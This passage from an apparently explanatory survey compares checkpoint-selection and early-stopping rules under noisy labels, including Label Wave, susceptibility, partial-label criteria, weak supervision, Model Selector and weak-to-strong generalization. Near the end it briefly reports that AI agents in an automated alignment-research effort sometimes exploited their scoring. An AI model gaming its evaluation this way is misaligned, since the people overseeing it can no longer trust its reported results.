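An older rule needs the noise rate instead. Song, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, proposed stopping when the error on the noisy training labels falls to the noise rate τ. If 40% of the labels are wrong, training stops once the network disagrees with 40% of all the labels. They justified this by assuming that a network fits all the correct labels before it fits any of the wrong ones, so the labels it still disagrees with at that point would be exactly the wrong ones.

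In real networks, the two phases overlap. Suppose 600 of 1,000 training examples have the correct label. A network that fits 500 of these and 100 of the wrong labels also has a training error of 40%. The error equals τ whenever the number of wrong labels the network has fitted equals the number of correct ones it has missed. That number can be small or large, and the training error is the same either way.

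Song and colleagues describe the ideal stopping point with two measures. Memorisation precision is the share of fitted labels that are correct, and memorisation recall is the share of correct labels that the network has fitted. They regard the point where the two curves cross as the best compromise. Both fractions have the same numerator, so they are equal exactly when the network has fitted as many labels as there are correct ones. The training error then equals τ, apart from a small difference because Song and colleagues use the predictions of several recent epochs to judge whether a label is fitted. The rule therefore finds the crossing even when their assumption is false. If the assumption holds, precision and recall are also both 100% there.

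The rule would have worked reasonably well on the MNIST runs with 40% noise. At epoch 5, close to the best epoch, the training error was 40.9%, so the rule would have stopped training soon afterwards, probably before memorisation began around epoch 12. But it depends on a good estimate of τ. With 40% pair noise, the symmetric formula of Chen, Liao and colleagues gave only 29%, and a network can't reach that training error without fitting more than a quarter of the wrong labels. If the estimate is too high, training stops before the network has learned the correct labels. And if a small or strongly regularised network never reaches a training error of τ, the rule never stops training.

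Song and colleagues used the rule as the first half of a longer method, Prestopping. After the stopping point, the method continues training only on examples whose recorded label matches the network's most frequent recent prediction, updating this set as it goes. With 40% pair noise, Prestopping or its extended version had a test error 5.1 to 17.0 points below that of the other noise-handling methods they tried. These figures measure the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of the stopping point. A second version, which chose the stopping point with clean validation labels, was more accurate overall. Song and colleagues suggest that stopping slightly before the training error reaches τ would help. They also found that networks memorise pair noise sooner than symmetric noise, which makes the assumption behind the rule less accurate for pair noise.

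### How readily a model fits random labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* starts from a different observation, that accurate models are slow to fit a wrong label. In one test, the researchers further trained two networks of the same design, each on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network with a clean test accuracy of 95.4% took 99 steps to predict "cat", while the other, which had been trained on noisy data and had an accuracy of 58.4%, took two.

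Their measure, called susceptibility, replaces this long test with a single step on a small batch:

1. Take a batch of images, such as 128 from the training set, and give each a random label.
2. After each epoch of normal training, calculate the loss on this batch.
3. Copy the network, train the copy for one step on the batch, and calculate the loss again.
4. Record how far the loss fell, discard the copy, and continue normal training.
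5. Average the recorded falls over all the epochs so far.

A high average means the network adapts easily to random labels. The procedure needs no correct labels, no noise rate and no additional images. It averages over epochs because a single step has almost no effect when the step size is close to zero, as it often is late in training. Averaging also makes susceptibility slow to react. If the loss falls by 0.1 in each of 50 epochs and then by 0.6 in the 51st, susceptibility rises only from 0.10 to 0.11.

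Low susceptibility isn't enough to identify a good model, since a network that always answers "deer" may have learned nothing. The researchers therefore also require high accuracy on the noisy training labels. They train a pool of models and keep those with below-average susceptibility and above-average training accuracy. The two averages split the pool into four groups, and the table gives the average clean test accuracy of each.

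| Training accuracy | Susceptibility | CIFAR-10, 50% noise | Clothing1M | CIFAR-10, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 76.0% | 61.8% | 87.2% |
| High | High | 70.6% | 57.9% | 85.4% |
| Low | Low | 52.5% | 51.3% | 77.9% |
| Low | High | 58.2% | 51.4% | 78.5% |

The first group had the best average on each of the three datasets, but a practitioner has to pick a single model. The results suggest choosing the one with the highest training accuracy among those with low susceptibility. After the researchers removed the more susceptible half of the CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between training accuracy and clean test accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.95.

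They also compared this approach with noisy validation by measuring how well each ranked a pool of CIFAR-10 models. The table gives each ranking's Kendall correlation with the ranking by clean test accuracy, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Examples used | Noisy validation | Susceptibility, then training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
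| 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Susceptibility had a large advantage when the validation sets were small, but noisy validation was better with 10,000 examples. Low correlations are partly inevitable with small sets, since ten examples allow only eleven scores. The comparison may also favor susceptibility, because its correlation covers only the models left after filtering, about half of the pool, while noisy validation apparently ranked the whole pool.

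The advice for choosing a checkpoint within one run is less exact. The researchers recommend a checkpoint from before susceptibility rises sharply, or the last one if there is no sharp rise, but they give no threshold for "sharply". In their plots, the rises came at the epochs when the networks began to fit wrong labels.

### The rules side by side

Baygorrea and Gomes compared Label Wave and several other rules with noisy validation on the same MNIST runs. They again used half of the test images for validation and half for measuring the loss. The table shows the loss under symmetric noise, in percentage points, for these rules and repeats the earlier figures for the final epoch and noisy validation.

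| Rule | 0% noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final epoch | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of average complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Peak of complexity variance | 1.9 | 7.8 | 25.1 | 46.1 | 64.7 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 labels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
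| Noisy validation, 500 labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave, k = 1 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, k = 3 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Label Wave, k = 5 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |

The second rule ends training when the training loss has fallen by less than 1% over five epochs. By then the network has memorised most of the wrong labels, so the rule is hardly better than keeping the final checkpoint.

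Baygorrea and Gomes ran Label Wave with nine settings, combining an averaging window k of 1, 3 or 5 with a patience of 3, 5 or 10. Patience made no difference at noise rates from 20% to 80%, because the count had one clear early minimum and then rose. Increasing k by two delayed the selected epoch by about one epoch, as expected of an average over past values. At 80% noise, accuracy falls so quickly after its peak that a delay of two epochs raised the loss in accuracy from 1.1 to 5.6 points.

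At 80% noise, Label Wave with k = 1 did about as well as noisy validation with 5,000 labels, and better than noisy validation with 1,000. The difference between Label Wave and the 5,000-label result is well within the uncertainty, with 95% intervals of 0.4 to 2.0 points for Label Wave and 0.2 to 1.5 for noisy validation. Because the validation images came from the test set, the comparison measures only how well each rule chose an epoch and leaves out Label Wave's advantage of keeping all the data for training.

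### Why the complexity rule failed at high noise

Baygorrea and Gomes had set out to study statistical complexity, a measure from physics. For predicted probabilities p₁ to p_N over N classes, it is the product of two terms that each run from 0 to 1:

C = [−Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln N] · [N/(N − 1) · Σ (pₖ − 1/N)²].

The first term measures uncertainty and the second measures the distance from equal probabilities. C is zero when a prediction is uniform or completely certain. With ten classes, it peaks at 0.25, when the most likely class has a probability of about 0.76 and the others are equally likely. The rule averages C over the training examples and keeps the epoch with the highest average.

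Before their main runs, Baygorrea and Gomes predicted that this rule would lose less accuracy than the better of the final epoch and the levelling-off rule. It lost 16.3 points less on average, so the prediction counts as confirmed, but both baselines are very poor. At 60% and 80% noise, Label Wave and noisy validation were far better than the complexity rule.

The probabilities a network should predict before memorising any labels help explain the failure. With 40% symmetric noise, the best prediction for a recorded label is 0.60 for the true digit and about 0.04 for each other digit. This gives C = 0.21, already close to the maximum. With 80% noise, the true digit gets only 0.20 and C is about 0.01, so average C can approach its peak only when the network becomes confident by memorising labels. In these runs, complexity peaked around epoch 32 and accuracy around epoch 3. Baygorrea and Gomes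 also link the peak to confidence passing through an intermediate range, although their experiment couldn't separate rising confidence from memorisation at high noise rates.

They then changed the conditions one at a time. The table gives the average loss over the noise rates tested, which were 20% to 80% for symmetric noise and 40% or less for pair noise.

| Condition | Complexity | Noisy validation, 1,000 labels | Label Wave, k = 1 |
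|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric | 22.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| … with step size following a cosine curve | 23.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| … with weight decay | 23.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| … with another optimiser | 25.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, symmetric | 18.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, pair noise | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pair noise | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Under pair noise, complexity typically peaked within the first two epochs, so the rule stopped too early. Label Wave lost little with the cosine schedule, which partly addresses the concern about changing step sizes. But its minimum came within the first few epochs, when a cosine schedule has barely reduced the step size. Cutting the step size abruptly early in training would be a harder test.

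All of these runs used the same small network, two easy image datasets and artificial label noise that depended only on the true class. Memorisation began well after the best epoch, which gave Label Wave a clear minimum, but learning and memorisation may overlap more on harder data. Baygorrea and Gomes wrote their own version of Label Wave from its published description, so the original may behave somewhat differently. They didn't test the noise-rate rule or susceptibility.

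The rules that use only training data also don't account for systematic errors, such as the ravens at dusk labelled as crows. A network can learn these errors as early as any other pattern, and nothing in the rules would stop training before it does.

### Clean labels behind a label-free rule

A rule that needs no clean labels can still perform well because someone used clean labels to choose it or its settings. Baygorrea and Gomes acknowledge this about their results. They ranked 16 rules that needed no clean or held-out labels: the nine Label Wave settings, five versions of the complexity rule, the variance rule and one based on the entropy of the predicted classes. The ranking used clean accuracy on the validation half of the images, for five of the ten random seeds. The three Label Wave settings with k = 1 tied for first, and they chose the one with a patience of 3. On the other seeds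 and the other half of the images, it lost 0.5 points on average, compared with 0.8 for noisy validation with 1,000 labels.

Using new seeds and images protects against a lucky score, but a practitioner with only noisy labels still could not have chosen k this way. Averaged over noise rates from 20% to 80%, Label Wave lost 0.4 points with k = 1, 1.1 with k = 3 and 1.9 with k = 5, while noisy validation with 1,000 labels lost 0.8. Whether Label Wave beats noisy validation in this experiment therefore depends on k, and the best k was chosen using clean labels.

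Following the published advice on k would have meant choosing a different value. Yuan and colleagues compared five windows by how closely the averaged count followed test accuracy. The correlation was strongest at k = 3 (−0.96) and weakest at k = 1 (−0.86). This analysis also used clean test labels, and it measured the fit over a whole curve, which is weak evidence about whether the minimum falls at the right epoch. Yuan and colleagues don't state which window and patience they used for their main results, so readers can't tell how much those results depend on tuning.

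Prestopping has a similar dependence. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, Song and colleagues tried using the last 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 epochs to judge whether the network had fitted a label. They chose 10 because it usually gave the lowest test error, and used it in all their experiments, including those on the same two datasets. The noise-rate version also used the true rate of the artificial noise, which a practitioner would have to estimate.

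Susceptibility depends much less on clean labels. Its two thresholds are averages over the pool of models, which anyone can calculate, although adding several poor models to the pool moves both. For the comparison with noisy validation, the researchers set the threshold to keep about half of the models, then ran what they call a sanity check to confirm that the filter had kept the model with the highest test accuracy. A practitioner without clean labels could not repeat this check and would not notice if the filter had removed the best model.

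The complexity rule is the only method here that its researchers fixed in writing before the main runs, and it lost 60 points at 80% noise. This result is a fair measure of how a new rule performs when researchers commit to it without clean labels to check it.

One could instead choose k by holding out some noisy labels in a pilot run, then train on all the data with the chosen k. Baygorrea and Gomes did not try this. It would be hardest at 80% noise, where k matters most. The 4.6-point gap in clean accuracy between k = 1 and k = 5 shrinks to 0.5 points when measured on noisy labels, or five matches in 1,000. If the two checkpoints disagree on a tenth of the examples, the standard error of that difference with 1,000 held-out labels is also about 0.5 points, so a single pilot run could easily lead to the wrong choice of k.

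## What a small set of clean labels is worth

Even when a dataset has no clean labels, somebody can often make a few. An ornithologist could check 200 bird photographs in an afternoon. Those labels could help choose a checkpoint or go into the training set.

If the noise is symmetric, a few clean labels add little to the choice of checkpoint, because noisy labels are nearly as useful and far more plentiful. Suppose two checkpoints disagree on an example and one of them is right. A clean label always matches the right one, while a noisy label may match the other or neither. With noise rate η, c classes and checkpoints of similar accuracy, one clean label is therefore worth this many noisy ones:

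(1 − η + η/(c − 1)) / (1 − cη/(c − 1))²

The numerator is the chance that the noisy label matches either checkpoint's prediction, and the denominator is the square of the slope that relates noisy to clean accuracy.

| Noise rate (ten classes) | Noisy labels worth one clean label | Clean labels worth 5,000 noisy ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 3,700 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 2,400 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 1,200 |
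| 80% | 23 | 210 |

Adding 200 clean labels to 5,000 noisy validation labels would help almost not at all at 40% noise, but at 80% noise the 200 would be about as useful as the whole noisy set. Clean labels are also far more useful when accuracy on noisy labels ranks models in the wrong order. Unless the transition matrix is known, no number of noisy labels would show that model G is more accurate than F, or that a model has learned to label ravens at dusk as crows.

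### Scoring a model on candidate labels

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of clean validation labels for a related kind of flawed data. In partial-label learning, each example has a set of candidate classes, one of which should be the true class. For example, an annotator who is unsure about a photograph can answer "crow or raven". The usual definition of the problem allows no clean labels, yet most researchers tune hyperparameters on a clean validation set. The paper's benchmark, PLENCH, compares 27 algorithms on 11 datasets under several selection criteria.

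**Covering rate (CR)** is the fraction of held-out examples whose predicted class ŷ is in the candidate set S:

CR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ ∈ Sᵢ]

Here 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If every set contains a single class, the covering rate equals noisy validation accuracy.

**Approximated accuracy (AA)** gives partial credit, based on the probabilities p that the model itself assigns to the candidates:

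AA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ ∈ Sᵢ] · pᵢ(ŷᵢ) / Σₖ∈Sᵢ pᵢ(k)

Suppose the set is "crow or raven" and the model gives 0.6 to raven, 0.3 to crow and 0.1 to robin. The prediction "raven" counts as 1 towards CR and as 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 towards AA.

**Oracle accuracy (OA)** is ordinary accuracy on the true classes y of the validation examples:

OA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Because the problem rules out clean labels, Wang and colleagues let OA compare only the last checkpoint of each hyperparameter setting. They also report OA with early stopping, which can choose any checkpoint, and say that this may be the most common criterion in papers on partial-label learning.

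### When candidate labels rank models correctly

Assume that every wrong class has the same probability a of being in the candidate set. A model with accuracy A then has an expected covering rate of A + (1 − A)a, and solving for A gives

A = (CR − a) / (1 − a).

The expected covering rate rises linearly with accuracy, so the model with the higher expected covering rate is also more accurate. Wang and colleagues prove this for the two standard ways of generating artificial candidate sets. One picks a set at random from all those that contain the true class, except the full list of classes. The other starts with the true class and adds each wrong class independently with a fixed probability.

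The slope 1 − a scales differences in accuracy, just as the slope for symmetric noise does. The main dataset in PLENCH has 4.87 candidates per image out of ten classes. If all wrong classes were equally likely to be candidates, a would be 3.87/9 = 0.43, and differences in accuracy would shrink to 57% of their size. Symmetric noise at 40% shrinks them by almost the same amount.

The ranking can fail when some wrong classes appear in the sets more often than others. If annotators added "crow" to every set, a model that always answered "crow" would have a covering rate of 100%. For such cases, Wang and colleagues prove only that the covering rate exceeds the accuracy A by at most (1 − A)γ, where γ is the highest probability with which any wrong class enters a set. With γ = 0.6, a model with 90% accuracy can have a covering rate of up to 96%, so it could rank above a model with 94% accuracy,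 whose covering rate can be as low as 94%.

AA can handle popular wrong classes under different conditions. A given set must be equally likely whichever of its members is the true class, so annotators would have to answer "crow or raven" as often for a crow as for a raven that looks the same. The model's probabilities must also be right. The partial credit for each prediction then equals the chance that it is correct, so the expected AA equals accuracy.

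The second requirement is a serious weakness, because AA scores a model using the model's own probabilities. If a model labels a raven as a crow, with a probability of 0.98 for crow and 0.01 for raven, it gets 0.99 of a point when both labels are in the set. AA approaches CR as a model becomes more certain and is lower for a less certain one, so it can favour a confident model over a more accurate one. Wang and colleagues warn that the probabilities are unreliable early in training, and for algorithms whose loss functions do not reward accurate probabilities.

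### What clean validation labels added

Wang and colleagues tested the criteria on PLCIFAR10, a version of CIFAR-10 in which ten crowdworkers labelled each of the 50,000 training images and could tick several classes. The "Aggregate" version combines every class the ten workers ticked, and only 0.13% of its sets lack the true class. The "Vaguest" version keeps the largest set from any one worker. It averages 3.49 candidates per image, and 17.56% of its sets lack the true class. In both versions, some wrong classes appeared more often than others, so the conditions for CR do not hold exactly.

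The table gives clean test accuracy with a residual network. The averages cover the 26 algorithms tested on images.

| Algorithm | CR | AA | OA, last checkpoint | OA with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN, Aggregate | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| ABLE, Aggregate | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| OP-W, Aggregate | 78.9% | 78.7% | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| MCL-GCE, Aggregate | 60.6% | 58.3% | 32.3% | 62.3% |
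| MCL-MSE, Aggregate | 61.0% | 10.0% | 55.1% | 63.2% |
| LWS, Aggregate | 55.3% | 26.4% | 55.5% | 56.2% |
| Average, Aggregate | 69.2% | 64.5% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Average, Vaguest | 67.2% | 60.4% | 66.9% | 68.8% |

Replacing the candidate sets with true labels improved accuracy by an average of 0.9 points on Aggregate and 1.6 on Vaguest when both criteria could select any checkpoint. With a second type of network, the gains were 1.0 and 1.8 points. The benefit differed between algorithms: on Vaguest, ALIM gained 5.1 points and GA almost nothing. Using oracle selection for only some algorithms would therefore distort a comparison.

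Being able to choose a checkpoint mattered more than having clean labels, which can't help if every candidate has already deteriorated. CR, which could choose a checkpoint, did better on average than OA restricted to the last one, and it was ahead for 14 of the 26 algorithms on Aggregate and 17 on Vaguest. Much of its average lead on Aggregate comes from MCL-GCE, which had an accuracy of 32.3% at the selected last checkpoint and 60.6% at the one CR chose.

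AA was much less reliable. For MCL-MSE, selecting by AA gave a model no better than guessing. This may be because a model that puts all its confidence in the same class for every example has an AA equal to the share of sets containing that class, which is nearly half on average. A more accurate model that spreads its confidence over several classes can easily have a lower AA.

On small datasets, even clean validation labels don't always identify the best checkpoint. On Lost, a dataset of 1,122 faces to match with names, OA with early stopping did worse than OA on the last checkpoint for 6 of 20 algorithms, by as much as 3.4 points for IDGP, although Wang and colleagues describe early stopping as an upper bound. These differences are within about two standard deviations, and a mediocre checkpoint can easily score well by chance on a small validation set.

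PRODEN is a simple algorithm from 2020, but it was among the best under every criterion on Aggregate. In *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) blame unsystematic model selection and inconsistent experiments for the field's low opinion of such early algorithms.

### Training on the clean labels instead

If true labels improve selection by only a point or two, they may be more useful in the training set. Wang and colleagues tested this in a pilot experiment on both versions of PLCIFAR10. For one group of models, they tuned hyperparameters on a clean validation set. For the other, they kept the default hyperparameters and added the same examples to the training data, each with its true class as the only candidate. They trained all the models for the same number of steps. For many algorithms that need little tuning, training on the clean labels gave higher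 accuracy than using them for tuning.

The default hyperparameters could have given the training group an advantage, because they came from earlier work in which tuning on clean labels was common and CIFAR-10 was widely used. Someone with a new kind of data has no such defaults. The pilot is therefore good evidence for training on clean labels when reasonable settings are already known, but weaker evidence otherwise.

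*Weaker Than You Think* tested methods that train a model on labels produced by rules. These methods needed clean validation labels to improve clearly on the rules themselves. But the standard validation sets for the eight English text datasets tested contained between 178 and 12,000 clean examples, and a language model trained only on those examples beat nearly all the methods that used them for validation.

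The researchers then reduced the number of clean labels. When used for validation, clean labels helped most up to about 30 per class, and adding more helped little on most datasets. The researchers also compared training directly on the clean labels with COSINE, one of the best methods for weak labels. COSINE did better with fewer than five clean labels per class, but with 10 to 20, direct training was usually as good or better. Direct training needed more labels for finding names in text, and on one dataset it took 400 labelled sentences to match COSINE.

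The trained models used fixed hyperparameters, picked at random from published ranges, and the last checkpoint after 6,000 steps, so they needed no validation labels of their own. Overfitting the few clean examples did not seem to hurt, perhaps because the language model had learned so much from pretraining on ordinary text. It might hurt a network trained from scratch more.

### Using the same labels twice

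A user doesn't have to divide the clean labels between validation and training. *Weaker Than You Think* used all of them for both, one after the other:

1. Train on the weak labels, and use the clean labels to choose the checkpoint and hyperparameters.
2. Continue training the chosen model on the clean labels for a fixed number of steps.

Further training on the clean labels improved most methods, even with only five clean labels per class. The simplest method, ordinary training on the weak labels, gained the most and then matched or beat the more complex ones. With 50 clean labels per class, however, the weak labels added little. On six of the eight datasets, training on the weak labels and then the clean ones was less than 1% better than training on the clean labels alone.

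Clean labels helped most when they contradicted the weak ones. Accuracy was highest when around half of the clean labels agreed with the weak labels, and it fell substantially when more than 70% did. Examples on which both labels agree can reinforce the patterns the model learned from the rules. Checking labels that look doubtful may therefore be better than checking a random sample.

Labels used for both purposes can't give a fair estimate of the final model's accuracy, so that estimate requires a separate random sample. If the sample has 200 labels and accuracy is about 90%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a severe failure but too large to compare similar models.

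### How many clean labels make the noisy ones redundant

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier datasets were too easy. They confirmed that on four of the six, direct training needed fewer than 200 clean labels to catch up. They then built harder text tasks with more classes, unbalanced classes or specialised content, and wrote the labelling rules more carefully. The table compares the two-step procedure with training on the clean labels alone.

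| Task | Clean labels | Weak labels, then clean | Clean labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical relations, 10 classes | 100 | 62.5% | 50.4% |
| | 401 | 72.6% | 68.4% |
| | 1,607 | 82.0% | 81.6% |
| Voice commands, 18 classes | 127 | 81.1% | 75.3% |
| | 508 | 86.3% | 85.5% |
| | 2,033 | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| Unfair contract terms, 9 classes (F1) | 12 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| | 50 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| | 200 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

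Weak labels were clearly useful when clean ones were scarce. They remained useful for classifying contract terms, where more than 90% of the sentences belong to one class and a random sample contains few examples of the others. On two other tasks, sorting banking questions into 77 types and products into 31 categories, direct training needed more than 1,000 clean labels to match the results with weak labels.

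Part of the disagreement arises because one group counts total labels and the other counts labels per class. A thousand labels spread over 77 classes is only 13 per class, close to the 10 to 20 in *Weaker Than You Think*. But this doesn't explain the result for chemical relations, where direct training needed about 1,600 labels, or 160 per class, to match the F1 of the two-step procedure with the improved rules. That is twice as many as it needed with the old rules.

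The count of clean labels in this experiment also omits the correctly labelled examples that Zhang and colleagues looked at while writing their rules, 250 for the product categories and 24 for the contract terms. A fair comparison would give direct training those examples too. Adding 24 contract sentences to the 200 already counted would matter little, but adding 250 product examples to 1,000 would increase the number of clean labels by a quarter.

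### Choosing which examples to label

Clean labels help choose between two models only on examples where the models disagree, so most labels on randomly chosen examples are wasted. Models F and G disagree on 16% of the examples, and G is right in 10 of every 16 disagreements. A random sample needs about 400 clean labels for G's lead to reach two standard errors, and only about 64 of those labels fall on disagreements. Labelling just those 64 examples would give the same information about which model is better. Checkpoints from the same run agree even more often than F and G, so the saving should be larger.

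Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, extend this idea to large pools of trained models. Their method, Model Selector, needs only the predicted classes and works as follows:

1. Give every model the same probability of being the best.
2. For each unlabelled example, consider the possible labels and calculate how each would change these probabilities.
3. Ask for the true label of the example that is expected to leave the least uncertainty about which model is best.
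4. Multiply the probability of each model that was right by 1 − ε and of each that was wrong by ε, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the labelled examples.

Suppose there are four models, each with a probability of 25%. Labeling an example on which all four agree doesn't change these probabilities, whatever the label is. If two models predict "raven" and two predict "crow", then with ε = 0.45 the label "raven" raises the first two to 27.5% each and lowers the other two to 22.5% each.

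In theory, ε is the error rate of the best model. But a value of 0.1 would raise the first pair to 45% after a single label, and Okanovic and colleagues found that such large steps make the method overreact to early labels. The best values in their experiments were between 0.36 and 0.50. To choose ε without true labels, they used the models' own votes instead, usually the most common prediction for each example, and simulated the whole procedure with different values of ε. The values they found this way were within 0.01 of those found with true labels.

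The experiments covered 18 pools with more than 1,500 models in total. To identify the best model in every trial, Model Selector needed up to 94.15% fewer labels than the best rival method. Finding the exact best model is demanding and has limited practical value, because most trials defined the best model by its accuracy on about 1,000 examples, where chance can decide between close competitors. The next table shows the change in the number of labels needed to find a model within a given distance of the best. The last column gives the accuracy lost when the substitute labels chose the model.

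| Pool | Within 0.1% | Within 1% | Within 2% | Within 5% | Loss with substitute labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −70% | −54% | +1% | −35% | 3.49% |
| CIFAR-10, better models | −72% | −48% | −26% | +19% | 4.28% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | −73% | +12% | +35% | +42% | 1.08% |
| Emotions in dialogue | −40% | −21% | +5% | +17% | 0.96% |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | −41% | −41% | −41% | −41% | 15.93% |
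| Gas sensors (Drift) | +11% | +24% | +13% | +16% | 13.78% |

Model Selector saved labels in 14 of the 18 pools, by up to 72.41%, when the goal was to find a model within 1% of the best. When a model within 5% was good enough, it needed more labels than the best rival method in 11 pools. Okanovic and colleagues point out that many models are within 5% of the best, so finding one is easy anyway. Model Selector is therefore most useful when a fraction of a point matters.

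The substitute labels were good enough to set ε but not to choose a model. The loss from choosing with them was about 3.7 points for the median pool and reached 15.93 points on textual entailment. Unlike ordinary label noise, the errors in these labels come from the candidates themselves, so the labels favor models that share the common mistakes over a model that is right when most of the others are wrong. The gas sensor models are an extreme case, because their accuracy ranged from only 25% to 60% and the majority must often have been wrong.

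Examples chosen this way can't serve as a general test set. They are mostly ones on which the models disagree, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary examples.

### Early stopping when a weaker model supplies the labels

Models can also supply the noisy labels for training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this set-up at OpenAI to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on true labels, let it label new examples, and trained a larger model on the results. To measure success, they compared the larger model with its weak supervisor and with a copy trained on true labels:

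performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (copy trained on true labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the copy's is 90%, a student with 75% accuracy has recovered half of the gap. Each 10% of the gap equals 3 percentage points of accuracy.

When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. It could not have memorised labels that it had yet to see, so it was learning the supervisor's systematic mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured the damage by stopping at the best point according to the true test labels, which they call cheating. On language tasks, this recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end. Early stopping on the weak labels recovered only about 5 points more, a third of the possible gain. For a model that predicts which chatbot answers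 people prefer, the oracle added about 5 points. (Burns and colleagues note that the best accuracies may be slightly too high because the measurements are noisy.)

Noisy validation worked much less well here than in most of the image experiments, probably because it gives higher scores to models that repeat systematic label errors, as in the example of the ravens at dusk. Changing the training worked better than changing the stopping point. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, stopping on true labels instead of weak ones gave a 15-point advantage. A loss that pushes the student toward its own confident predictions reduced that advantage to about 5 points.

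Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels many times during development. To limit the resulting bias, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of these checks.

Later theory supports stopping early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with plenty of data, a student can surpass its supervisor early in training. The proof does not guarantee this at the end of training, and in the paper's experiments the student's accuracy often fell back to the supervisor's level or below. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that the student should not be trained too much on weak labels. Neither paper shows how to find the right stopping point without true labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to remove the problem by learning from a model's internal activations which weak labels to trust.

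The largest reported improvement came from automated research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. AI agents then raised this to 97% in five more days, working a combined 800 hours. But the score depends on true labels, so repeatedly adjusting methods to improve it is a form of oracle selection. Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in unexpected ways, and says the main bottleneck is finding measures that agents can optimize without overfitting. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then vanished in production. Overfitting to the test conditions would explain this, although a change of model or data could have had the same effect.

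## Why the best clean test accuracy is too high

Suppose the best-epoch accuracy (B) of a training run is 91.0% on the clean test set, and noisy validation picks a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 89.5%, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of clean examples. The gap of 1.5 points can have two sources. Perhaps the best checkpoint of the run has a true accuracy of 90.6% and happened to do 0.4 points better on these particular test images. The other 1.1 points are then real accuracy that noisy validation missed. In general,

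B − accuracy of the honest choice = (B − accuracy of the best checkpoint) + (accuracy of the best checkpoint − accuracy of the honest choice),

where every accuracy on the right except B is a true accuracy. The first bracket is sampling luck and the second is selection regret. A larger test set shrinks sampling luck but leaves the regret as it was. With a million clean test images, B would be very precise, and it would still describe a checkpoint that nobody could have located without clean labels.

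### The highest of many estimates

If a model's true accuracy is A, its accuracy on n test images has a standard error of √(A(1 − A)/n). At 90% accuracy on 10,000 images, that is 0.3 points. A single score is about as likely to be too high as too low. But the highest of many scores is too high on average, because it probably comes from a model that scored above its true accuracy by chance. For 100 independent scores from equally accurate models, the highest is on average about 2.5 standard errors above their true accuracy, or 0.75 points in this example.

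This bias is much larger on small test sets. DRTiD, a collection of retinal photographs in Ma and colleagues' benchmark, has 1,100 test images. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the best of 100 independent estimates is about 3.5 points too high.

| Independent, equally good models | Excess at 90% on 10,000 images | Excess at 70% on 1,100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
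| 10 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 0.75 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 4.5 points |

Averaging B over five runs with different random seeds does not remove the excess, because each of the five values is too high on average.

### Why one run inflates B less than a search over settings

The scores of checkpoints from one run are far from independent. As with noisy validation, they share much of their random error, and two checkpoints' scores can differ only because of images that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

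If any two of 100 models differ in this way on a fraction d of the images, the expected excess is roughly 2.5√(d/(2n)). Two independent models with 90% accuracy differ on 18% of the images, which gives the 0.75 points in the table. If the checkpoints differ on only 2%, the excess falls to 0.25 points. It is often smaller still, because most checkpoints of a noisy run are too far below the peak to be chosen by luck.

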